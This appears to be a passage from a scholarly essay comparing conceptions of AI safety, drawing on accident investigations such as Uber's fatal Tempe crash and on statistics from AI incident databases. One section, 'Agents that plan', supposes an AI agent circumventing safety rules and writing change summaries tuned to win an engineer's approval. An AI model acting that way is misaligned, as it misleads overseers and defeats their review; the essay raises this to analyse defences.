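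A defender of the rejoinder could say that the platform's intentions aren't the ones that count. If the software ought to follow a public consensus about fair treatment, the low pay could be an error. But this changes the error-based conception a great deal, because the standard is no longer what the designer intended, and somebody has to decide what the public consensus is.

At the Stanford meeting, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, proposed that AI should conform to the norms of the group that interacts with it. The audience asked which part of the group would set those norms. Answering that question takes politics or law as well as engineering, and anyone who accepts this is already close to the sociotechnical conception.

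Deliberate harm could also be treated as a matter for security rather than safety. At the same meeting, Shalaleh Rismani presented work applying hazard analysis from system safety to machine learning. When the audience asked about harms that people cause intentionally, she said that a security framework usually suits them better, although hazard analysis can treat some of them as failures of control. A security framework makes sense when the attacker is a hacker, but it is hard to see how it would work for the gig platform, where the supposed attacker owns the system, writes its objective and pays for its security tests.

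A system can therefore do serious harm while working as intended. Whether to call such a system "unsafe" depends on which harms the word should cover.

### Counting every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the broadest answer. They defend the simple definition based on harm reduction, which they call the Safety Conception. Under this definition, protecting gig workers from exploitative pay software and preventing human extinction would both count as AI safety projects.

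They believe that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but often don't act on it. To describe the mismatch, they borrow a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. A group's *manifest* concept is the one its members think they are applying, while its *operative* concept is the one that determines how they classify things in practice. For example, managers may think they promote employees on merit (their manifest concept of a good employee) when they really promote whoever stays latest at the office (their operative concept).

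Harding and Kirk-Giannini rely mostly on quotations as evidence. Some are broad definitions, such as the US AI Safety Institute's statement that it exists to advance the understanding and mitigation of risks from advanced AI. Others are narrower, such as the statement by the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, that it exists mainly because powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the field often operates as if it were only about catastrophes from future systems, or as if it were a branch of safety engineering.

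These quotations are weaker evidence than they seem, because when people write down what a field is for, they mainly reveal their manifest concept. What researchers publish and funders support reveals more about the operative concept, and the peer-reviewed papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh collected rarely addressed extinction directly.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's main argument, however, is about which concept of AI safety people ought to have. They say a good concept should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and using it should help to reduce harm. They argue that a concept limited to catastrophes explains the field badly, because techniques for understanding models or resisting attacks apply to small harms as well as large ones, and a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is the text it learned from. A concept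 limited to engineering would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power.

To show that the Safety Conception also reduces harm, they imagine a research community that ranks projects only by how much harm each can be expected to prevent. They compare it with communities that, before ranking projects, give low priority to any that address non-catastrophic harms or that aren't engineering. The first community should prevent more harm.

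This last step is nearly true by definition, because a community that always picks the most useful project does better than one that isn't allowed to. But adopting a broad definition doesn't make anyone good at picking. Nobody has a reliable way to rank the harm to underpaid drivers against a small chance of extinction, and a field that tries to cover both may lose the benefits of a division of labour.

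Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that even this broad definition leaves out questions about power and legitimacy, which "are not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction". A researcher who tries to reduce the harm that pay software does to drivers is therefore doing AI safety, but one who asks what entitles the platform to set pay this way may not be.

### Adding psychological harm and stopping there

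Fearnley and colleagues at the University of York define safety more narrowly. System safety has traditionally dealt with physical harm to people, property and the environment. They would add psychological harm, which they define as emotional or mental suffering or distress, and leave social, political and economic harms to AI ethics. Including psychological harm has some legal precedent, since Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". A system is unsafe only if the risk of harm is unacceptable, so a chatbot that sometimes frustrates people can still be safe.

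Fearnley and colleagues don't limit safety to malfunctions. One of their examples is Dora, an automated assistant that conducts clinical phone calls with patients of Britain's National Health Service. If Dora handles all the easy cases, clinicians may see only the difficult ones and burn out sooner. This is a prediction rather than a finding, but the harm would come from a system working exactly as intended, and they would count it as a safety problem. They decide what counts by the type of harm, whatever its cause. Someone can therefore hold a sociotechnical view of how harm arises and still want a fairly narrow list of the harms that count as safety problems.

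Their practical reason for stopping at psychological harm is that existing methods can't handle much more. A risk assessor has to identify a harm, analyse how likely and how severe it is, and judge whether the risk is acceptable. Damage to democracy is hard to assess this way because it is slow and indirect, and depends on politics and culture as well as AI. Toxic output from a chatbot is easier to assess. Fearnley and colleagues analyse it with a bow-tie diagram, which has the toxic output in the middle, its causes and preventive measures on the left, and its consequences and the measures to limit them on the right.

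They also worry that "safety" will stop meaning anything in particular. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety regulator also had to prevent discrimination and retain workers who had been laid off.

The hospital program is hard to classify under this scheme. Fearnley and colleagues list racial bias in access to health care as a systemic harm, but the patients whom the program overlooked also suffered physical harm from uncontrolled diabetes and high blood pressure. A safety assessor who counted the untreated illness but left the injustice to ethics, as Fearnley and colleagues might suggest, could easily have missed the illness too, because Obermeyer and colleagues found the overlooked patients by comparing Black and White people with the same score. They made this comparison mostly with hospital records and insurance claims, so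 at least some systemic harms are easier to measure than the York group fears.

In a later and more neutral paper, *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) describe how the meaning of "safety" has expanded. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the way concepts of harm spread outwards to new kinds of thing and downwards to milder ones. Bullying, for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression among children, and now includes the behaviour of adults at work. Starting from traditional safety science, Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has spread outwards to systemic injustice and existential risk, and downwards to emotional wellbeing.

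If they are right, extinction is as recent an addition to the concept of safety as discrimination, so nobody can appeal to the engineering tradition to include one and exclude the other. They see advantages in broadening the concept, such as pressure on developers to state which harms they have considered. They also warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept becomes useless in practice.

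### The objection to the word itself

Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, doubts that any definition will help. Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, was responding to a speech in which Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, said that AI safety had to address threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would presumably welcome that. Chen thinks that once politicians frame a dispute as a safety issue, the remedies are limited to standards, audits and reporting requirements, and nobody has to discuss the surveillance and the decline in workers' power that, in his view, make AI profitable.

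He supports this with a historical parallel from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and defined their "right to safety" as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence legitimate. Reformers then debated whether the police followed proper procedures, and the goal shifted from ending violence to modernising police bureaucracy. The equivalent for the gig platform would be an audit certifying that its pay software is accurate, secure and unbiased, while drivers earn the same as before.

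Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* gives a more recent example. When people see AI as a cold war with China, limits on the supply of advanced chips can become a safety measure. Calling them that obscures a political trade-off, because rising tension with China may increase existential risk as much as reduce it.

Deepak P thinks the language of safety has already influenced European law. He says that "safety" mostly referred to the safety of people in the EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act, whereas by December 2023 the European Parliament was announcing a deal to ensure that AI is safe. But he is comparing a draft law with a press release, which is poor evidence that the law changed.

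Chen's argument also needs more evidence than one analogy. He doesn't show that campaigners would achieve more if they avoided the word "safety", and the word hasn't always narrowed the debate. Fearnley and Habli cite British government documents that list systemic discrimination, influence on democracy and disruption to labour markets among the concerns of AI safety.

Later events give him some support, though. Britain has since renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report no longer lists bias among its risks. Both changes would probably have weakened the position of anti-discrimination campaigners who had relied on a broad official definition of safety.

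## What accident investigations show about components and organisations

Accident investigators have long dealt with machines that did what their designers specified and still killed people. They have to explain the deaths and recommend changes, so they can't stop at deciding whether to call the machine "unsafe". The field of system safety draws heavily on this work, and critics of the error-based conception rely on that field's theory of accidents. The AI cases these critics cite show serious organisational failures, but in the best-documented case, changing the software alone would probably have saved the victim.

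### Accidents as failures of control

In July 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany, killing 71 people, although the collision-avoidance systems in both were working. The systems instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who couldn't see these instructions, told the first crew to descend. They obeyed him and the second crew obeyed their system, so both aircraft descended. *Unsafe at any AUC* mentions an accident of this kind, in which the rules left it unclear whether pilots had to follow the automated system or could overrule it. Testing either system more thoroughly would not have made the rules clearer.

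Nancy Leveson attributes such accidents to inadequate control. In her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a system is a hierarchy of controllers. Each controller gives commands to the level below and receives feedback from it. A controller can be software, a pilot, a manager or a regulator.

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, applies the model to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. A controller needs a goal (including limits it must not cross), a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how the process behaves. Accidents often happen when the controller's model doesn't match reality. The controller may then give an unsafe command, fail to give a necessary one, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too long or too short a period. In the accident over Germany, the air traffic controller didn't know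 about an instruction that the first crew's system was giving them.

Leveson wants this account to replace explanations that trace a chain of events back to a "root cause". Investigators who follow a chain tend to stop at a broken part or a careless person. In her model they have to ask, at every level, which limit should have prevented the loss and why nobody enforced it.

Dobbe draws seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work, beginning with the maxim about reliability. Some of the others make claims about how accidents happen:

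- Leveson traces nearly all serious software accidents over a twenty-year period to flawed requirements, not coding errors.
- Operators make errors because of the conditions they work in, so preventing errors means changing those conditions.
- Systems drift towards higher risk, especially when managers are under pressure to cut costs.
- Blame makes people less willing to report problems.

The claim that software often does the wrong thing exactly as specified is closer to the error-based conception than critics usually acknowledge. A wrong objective function, the first problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", is a flawed requirement. Both sides can therefore accept the claim, but they disagree about whether to look for the remedy in the specification or in the organisation that wrote it.

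Dobbe's example from government is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax administration had used a system that classified people by risk. Many families fell into debt, and some had to sell their homes. In Dobbe's analysis, the model of the process did not include the effects of a false accusation on a household, so the system had no safeguard against them.

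### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last few seconds before the impact from the car's records.

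| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down, where she had put her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle"; predicts that she is stationary or travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
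| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Begins to steer 0.02 seconds before impact |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

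When the software finally predicted a collision, a rule held back emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm. After that delay, the car would brake hard only if doing so could avoid the collision altogether. By then hard braking couldn't, so the software planned a gentle slowdown instead. Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, yet the software gave her no warning when the one-second delay began.

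The car recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its software worked as Uber had designed it to, but the design was poor.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

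Uber supervised its road testing poorly. Its self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department and no manager responsible solely for the risks of road testing. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anybody had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

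Uber also trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators encountered them routinely. The company knew about the hazard but did not design its software to handle it.

The NTSB identified Uber's safety culture only as a source of contributing factors, but Raji and Dobbe write that the NTSB declared it the official cause. This error matters because their paper argues from the causes that official reports identify. Dobbe's later chapter reports the finding correctly.

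### Would either repair have been enough?

Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. According to the NTSB, the new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. Volvo had also installed automatic emergency braking in the car, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, this emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

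Both companies were testing their own products, and Volvo's simulation assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Still, the car didn't need to slow down much. Police calculated that Herzberg would have got clear with time to walk another 2.1 feet.

An organisational change would probably have been enough too. The operator had a clear line of sight to Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds, so a second person in the car, or a supervisor who had noticed the operator watching television, could well have prevented the death. Since either kind of repair would probably have prevented the crash, it makes little sense to call it "really" technical or "really" organisational.

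Some repairs may prevent more kinds of accident than others. Better software for recognising pedestrians helps the next pedestrian who crosses in the same way, while an alert operator or an independent braking system may also catch failures that nobody has anticipated. The NTSB reasoned roughly that an experimental system will have limitations, so the danger depends on the safeguards around it. All six of its recommendations concerned risk management or oversight, although Uber had already changed the software by then.

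### Where the braking rule came from

*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) analyses 48 public documents about the crash, including investigators' reports, Uber's own safety reviews and news stories, to explain why Uber made these choices. Macrae sorts the sources of risk into five kinds: structural (how parts of the system interact), organisational, technological, epistemic (gaps in what people know or learn) and cultural.

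The connections he draws between these are more informative than the categories. In November 2017, Uber reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. A few days later, it reportedly removed emergency braking capabilities to reduce sudden manoeuvres, saying this would avoid surprising other road users. Pressure to drive more miles reportedly contributed to the decision to use one operator per car. Staff had no authority to ground the fleet, and a few days before the crash a manager had recommended driving the cars no more than necessary.

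If these reports are right, the braking rule was partly a business decision, and an engineer who wanted to remove it would have had to persuade managers to accept a rougher ride. That supports the sociotechnical conception better than the NTSB's list of causes does, because it shows how an organisation's priorities can end up in the code.

The evidence for these links is also weaker, since it comes largely from news stories, some of them contested. Macrae calls his framework provisional, and because he built it from this crash, he can't also use the crash to test it. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) later extended the framework to health care and added patterns of resilience that may counter the risks.

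### The Tesla crash and the Watson project

On 7 May 2016, a truck crossed a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S driving on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The car didn't brake, and its driver, Joshua Brown, died. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the truck's white side against a bright sky. According to the NTSB findings quoted in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing its path. The design also let drivers disengage from driving for long periods and use Autopilot in ways the company warned against.

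Raji and Dobbe attribute both car crashes to people's lack of engagement with the safety features, rather than to how those features functioned. For Tesla, this is hard to reconcile with the NTSB finding they quote, that Autopilot's monitoring of the steering wheel "was not an effective method of ensuring driver engagement". The poor attention monitor and the inability to detect a crossing truck were both technical faults. The organisational failure was Tesla's decision to sell the system with both weaknesses and leave drivers to compensate for them.

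Software that could reliably detect crossing trucks would probably have saved Brown. Tesla could also have left the software unchanged and restricted Autopilot to roads without crossing traffic. In 2019, three years after Brown's crash, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under the side of a truck in what Macrae calls a seemingly near-identical sequence, which suggests that the lesson had still not been applied.

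IBM Watson failed in a different way at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which invested $62 million over five years in a Watson-based tool meant to advise on cancer treatment. According to Raji and Dobbe, the tool couldn't use patient records because of privacy law, so it relied on medical guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. It also couldn't adapt to new evidence. When a promising drug was approved in 2018 on the basis of 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, Watson did not change its recommendations based on so few cases.

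They say the project shut down as a result, but their source for the shutdown dates from 2017, so the 2018 drug can't have been the reason. They also report that no doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on actual patients, so the failure lost money but didn't harm anyone's health.

A better model might have rescued the project, but it would have needed the patient records, which better code could not supply. Stricter purchasing controls could have limited the loss without improving the model. The hospital's safeguards protected patients, because doctors didn't trust the tool and didn't use it. Watson is a poor example of an AI accident, but it illustrates the less familiar half of Leveson's maxim, that a system can be safe even when one of its components is unreliable.

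### Warnings that didn't stop a launch

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Joshua Kroll and three co-authors identify six conditions that recur in disasters: poor perception of risk, incentives that reward growth or speed, constant time pressure, suppression of bad news, the belief that safe components make a safe system, and a habit of pushing responsibility onto operators and users. They see the same conditions in AI companies, for example when developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety or when safety reviewers have no power to stop a release.

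One of their main examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings sealed the joints in its booster rockets. The rubber stiffened in cold weather, as the physicist Richard Feynman later demonstrated at a televised hearing, and let hot gas escape.

Hot gas had damaged these rings on earlier flights. The shuttle had returned safely each time, and people came to treat the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". The night before the launch, with very cold weather forecast, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended a delay. Officials at NASA challenged them, and the company's managers withdrew the recommendation.

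Challenger's booster joint failed because NASA launched the shuttle in colder weather than the joint could withstand. A better joint would have saved the crew, and so would waiting for warmer weather. NASA redesigned the joint, but in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the fuel tank damaged a wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to accept it, as they had accepted damage to the joints before Challenger. This is good evidence that a technical repair can fix one hazard while leaving in place the habits that produce the next one.

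*Unsafe at any AUC* also describes a more successful practice from the technology industry. Site reliability engineers, who keep online services running, get leaders to agree in advance how much failure is acceptable. Once a service exceeds that limit, new features have to wait. Challenger's engineers could object to the launch, but nobody had agreed beforehand that their objection would stop it. But these limits work partly because outages cost the company money. When the harm falls on someone else, managers have less reason to accept a limit, and the paper suggests that regulation may have to impose one.

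### Is "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction?

The Boeing 737 MAX also shows how evidence about a component can mislead. Boeing told regulators that a new flight-control subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. The version in the 737 MAX differed in important ways that Boeing didn't explain to pilots, and two of the aircraft crashed.

Developers of general-purpose AI face a harder version of this problem, because other companies use their models in ways the developers never studied. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, his response to the first International AI Safety Report, Dobbe points out that the report's glossary defines a system's safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". He thinks safety depends instead on who uses a system, for what, and with which safeguards. A model without a specified use leaves all three open, so he concludes that "safe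 general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that claims about such a model's safety are meaningless.

Dobbe also argues that software, unlike physical materials, doesn't limit what engineers can build, so developers keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should or shouldn't do. Leveson calls this the "curse of flexibility", and Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case. He says building products on someone else's model makes the problem worse, because it puts more distance between the programmers and the people who understand the work.

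Safety depends on context, but developers can still assess a model partly on its own. Electric motors are general-purpose components too, and nobody can say whether a motor is safe without knowing if it will drive a fan or a lift. Manufacturers therefore state the loads and conditions a motor can handle, and builders design around those limits. AI developers should likewise say which uses their safety evidence covers. Some properties of a model also matter in nearly every setting. A model that gives workable instructions for making a nerve agent to anyone who asks is dangerous in almost any product open to the public.

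The argument about complexity is stronger, because engineers can measure the limits of a motor but mostly can't measure those of a general-purpose model. Dobbe asks whether general-purpose AI is fundamentally unsafe and answers, "In some ways, yes". He recommends building something simpler for many safety-critical jobs.

### Choosing a cause

Authors have drawn different conclusions from the same facts about Tempe. The NTSB, which has a legal duty to determine probable causes, ranked the operator's distraction above Uber's management as a cause. *Unsafe at any AUC* treats the operator as a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who is blamed for a failure in a system they had little control over. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide.

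The term fits only partly, since the operator had a clear view and probably enough time to act. But Uber had already caught 18 operators using phones, so it had good reason to expect that some would stop watching.

Hindsight makes these judgements harder. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* warns that investigators tend to see what an operator did wrong and forget what seemed sensible at the time. The same caution applies to managers, although critics mention this less often. After a death, a warning that a manager ignored looks decisive, but a large company may receive many similar warnings about accidents that never happen. An investigator who keeps widening the boundary of the system will nearly always find a flawed culture.

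Investigators also mostly study disasters. *Unsafe at any AUC* says that the preconditions for disaster are widespread in the information technology sector. If so, most companies with those preconditions haven't had a disaster, so finding rushed work after a crash doesn't show that it made the crash much more likely. Showing that would require comparing similar organisations with and without accidents.

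Researchers have also studied "high-reliability organisations", which succeeded in avoiding accidents. *Machine Failing* (2024) cites the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines, which have excellent safety records despite complex technology. Researchers credit practices such as deferring to expertise and learning from failures. This suggests that organisation makes a real difference to safety, although choosing organisations because they succeeded has the same weakness as choosing them because they failed.

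The AI literature also relies heavily on very few cases. Raji and Dobbe, Dobbe's chapter, Macrae and *Unsafe at any AUC* all discuss the crash in Tempe, so their agreement about it is much weaker evidence than four separate investigations would be. Their work does explain how organisational failures can make a technical weakness fatal.

### Agents that plan

An AI agent, which plans and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal, might look for a way around a safety rule that blocks that goal. Uber's car could misclassify a pedestrian, but it couldn't do this. Leveson developed her model for other kinds of machine, and *Unsafe at any AUC* lists the model's usefulness for AI as an open question, in particular whether the tools need to change for systems that learn from examples instead of following written procedures.

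The lessons of system safety may carry over to AI agents that plan, because the field has always dealt with components that plan, namely people. Operators take shortcuts, adapt procedures and respond to incentives, and Leveson's model accounts for this. Lessons about human supervision should carry over especially well, since they depend more on the supervisor's psychology than on the machine. The inattentive operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. An engineer who has approved many good changes by an AI agent may also review the next one less carefully.

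Other lessons depend on an assumption of good faith that may not hold for machines. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends generally assuming that the people in a system are acting in good faith to avoid failure. An AI agent might not be doing so if it is pursuing a goal that its developers didn't intend.

Suppose an agent edits a company's payment software and writes the summaries that an engineer reads before approving each change. In Leveson's terms, the engineer's feedback now comes from the agent she is supposed to control. A second engineer will probably catch some of the agent's honest mistakes, but adds little protection if the agent has learned which summaries win approval and both engineers read the same one. A hazard analysis could identify the dependence on the agent's summaries, but the company would need research on the model itself to find out whether the agent was misleading anyone.

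System safety offers one defence that doesn't require knowing the agent's goals, which is to design the hazard out. An agent with no access to the payment system can't send money to the wrong account unless it gets access some other way. Such limits make the agent less useful, so managers will be tempted to relax them after a long run without trouble. But a long run doesn't rule out a fatal accident. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before one of them killed Elaine Herzberg.

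## What collections of AI incidents show about the sources of harm

Accident investigators study a few events in detail, while incident databases hold thousands of cases that their editors usually know only from news stories. Researchers have tried counting these cases to test the claim that most serious harm from AI comes from something other than technical error. Their estimates of the share of incidents caused mainly by the AI itself range from about 15% to about 70%, and much of that gap comes from differences in what they chose to record about each case.

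### How an event gets into a database

Most of this research draws on three public collections. Volunteers submit material to the AI Incident Database, mainly news articles, and human editors review it. The database accepts alleged harms and near misses. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and that most of them send in articles they happen to read. The AIAAIC repository (short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began with cases that journalism professionals collected. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reports that on 17 June 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,505 records and the AIAAIC repository held 2,249.

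The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection with far less human review. Software groups news articles that seem to cover the same event, and language models decide whether each group describes an incident, a hazard that could plausibly lead to one, or neither. Articles about the same event can be counted as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart, and the collection also includes general stories about trends. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it. When they searched it for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 entries. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained.

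All three collections depend heavily on the press because few laws require companies to report AI incidents, and none of those laws requires anyone to publish the reports.

### Inferring a cause from a news story

Reporters seldom find out why a system failed, so coders often have to guess. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes one way to do this. The coder first identifies what the system was for, which the report nearly always makes clear. The coder then uses earlier incidents with similar systems, along with technical expertise, to infer how the system worked and what went wrong. In a trial on 41 incidents, coders listed an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident and marked about half of all their labels as "potential" rather than "known". A weakness of this method is that a wrong guess about one incident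 can influence the coding of the next.

Broad labels also lose information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of two vehicle collisions that an analyst might classify under the same harm (physical injury) and the same technical cause (conditions unlike the training data), even though different road events triggered them and the software failed in different ways.

### 1,331 incidents involving children

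*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of the causal claim. The researchers collected public reports of incidents in which AI was materially involved and someone under 18 plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. Of the 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two researchers coded the incidents, giving each the single failure mode "most proximal" to the harm, and settled disagreements by discussion.

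| Type of failure | Incidents | Share | Most common failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational and contextual | 779 | 59% | Violation of contextual norms (398), breach of governance rules (227), over-reliance or misleadingly humanlike design (146) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Poor robustness or reliability (128), fabricated content (47) |
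| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information (nearly all) |

They conclude that harm to children from AI is "overwhelmingly sociotechnical rather than merely model-internal".

A third of the incidents involved the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of minors. In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, students used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which then spread through messaging groups. The app worked as designed, and a more accurate one would have made the harm worse. The girls had never used it, so no warning or age check aimed at users would have protected them.

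In another case, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after forming a relationship over several months with a chatbot persona on Character.AI, a companion service. Jiao and colleagues classify the case as over-reliance or misleadingly humanlike design. They add that the service had no procedure for directing users who showed signs of self-harm to crisis help, and that it offered emotionally intimate conversation to a minor. Developers usually test for safety one reply at a time, but every reply could stay within the rules while months of conversation made a child dependent on the chatbot.

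That is an argument about what can happen, since Jiao and colleagues don't go through the boy's conversations to show that each reply was acceptable. The case is also stronger evidence against testing single replies than against testing models, because a developer could test a model by simulating conversations that last weeks and judging each as a whole. Jiao and colleagues recommend judging whole conversations, but they also want parents to be able to see what is happening and services to be required to act on signs of danger, which no test of a model can provide.

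To check the coding, Jiao and colleagues compared the two coders' independent labels for 150 incidents. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for failure modes. By convention, firm conclusions need an alpha above 0.80, so the researchers call every finding that depends on failure modes "provisional".

The totals in the table may be somewhat more dependable than 0.67 suggests. The coders had most trouble telling violations of contextual norms from breaches of governance rules, and improper use from malicious use. Both categories in each pair fall in the same row, so confusing them doesn't change the totals. But agreement only shows that two people applied the rules in the same way, and the totals depend heavily on those rules.

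### One cause per incident

Recording only the most proximal failure hides joint causes. The Almendralejo case is coded as misuse, which leaves out the app's lack of any restriction on depicting real children. Conversely, when a school weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, Jiao and colleagues coded the incident as model behaviour. That leaves out the armed response, which they blame for the incident's severity. A coder who recorded the Uber crash in Tempe this way would have to choose between the operator's inattention and the software's braking rule.

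The largest failure mode, "violation of contextual norms", is also hard to interpret. In 2023, Snap added a chatbot called My AI to an app with many under-age users, and it discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues say this was primarily a violation of contextual norms rather than a model defect. That is reasonable, since the same answers might have been fine for adults. But the accounts were registered with the users' ages, so an engineer could just as reasonably call the chatbot's failure to adjust its answers a defect.

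Other researchers have classified a very similar failure as technical. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), whose approach inspired Jiao and colleagues, include "failure to comply with contextual norms" as a failure mode in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They define it more narrowly, as failing to meet users' expectations (by producing gibberish, for example), and put it under development and evaluation, alongside hallucination.

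Reclassifying all 398 violations of contextual norms as model behaviour would raise that row from 15% to 45% of incidents and reduce the human, organisational and contextual row from 59% to 29%. That would be a mistake, because some of the violations surely involve a decision to deploy a system where it didn't belong. But whether model failure looks like a minor cause or the largest one depends on how coders classify this one label.

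### Products that don't work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) take the opposite approach to the records in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, writing that "deployed AI systems often do not work." They complain that critics of AI tend to believe the marketing as readily as customers do, and then debate whether it is ethical to use a product without asking whether it works. If it doesn't, there is little to debate, because it has no benefits to weigh against the harm.

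"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" examines 283 of more than 800 cases in the AIAAIC repository, all from 2012 to 2021, in which a product described as AI or data-driven caused harm by failing. It excludes failures in the surrounding infrastructure or environment. Because this removes most other sources of harm, the sample can't show what share of harm is technical, but it does show the many ways a product can fail. Some products attempt the impossible, such as inferring criminality from a person's face. Others have engineering flaws, break down under real conditions, or can't do what the seller claimed.

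One of their cases began in 2014, when the BBC found organised cheating in English tests taken by international students in Britain. The testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office didn't have the expertise to check these results but started cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Of 12,500 people who appealed, 3,600 won, though only a fraction of those did so by disproving the accusation.

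Idaho built a formula to set limits on assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. The historical data were so poor that the formula's builders had to discard two-thirds of the records. When people appealed against cuts, the officials who reviewed their cases felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula.

Both cases involve bad technology and an organisation that trusted it too much. Raji and colleagues count the lack of a working appeals process as a missing safety feature, and misleading sales claims as a type of failure, so they use "not working" to mean much more than malfunctioning. This helps explain how Raji could also write, with Dobbe, that technical malfunction is hardly ever the reported cause of AI accidents. Raji and colleagues' list of products that don't work includes hospital algorithms that put healthy patients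 ahead of sick ones. That fairly describes the program Obermeyer and colleagues studied, even though it predicted spending accurately.

They are still a good practical reason to test technology. Measuring whether a product works is usually easier than agreeing on whether an institution is using it fairly, and a competent check of the voice recognition results could have protected many students without any reform of immigration policy. But the Home Office had to want such a check, and it didn't seek an expert opinion at that stage.

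### Different questions about the same kind of record

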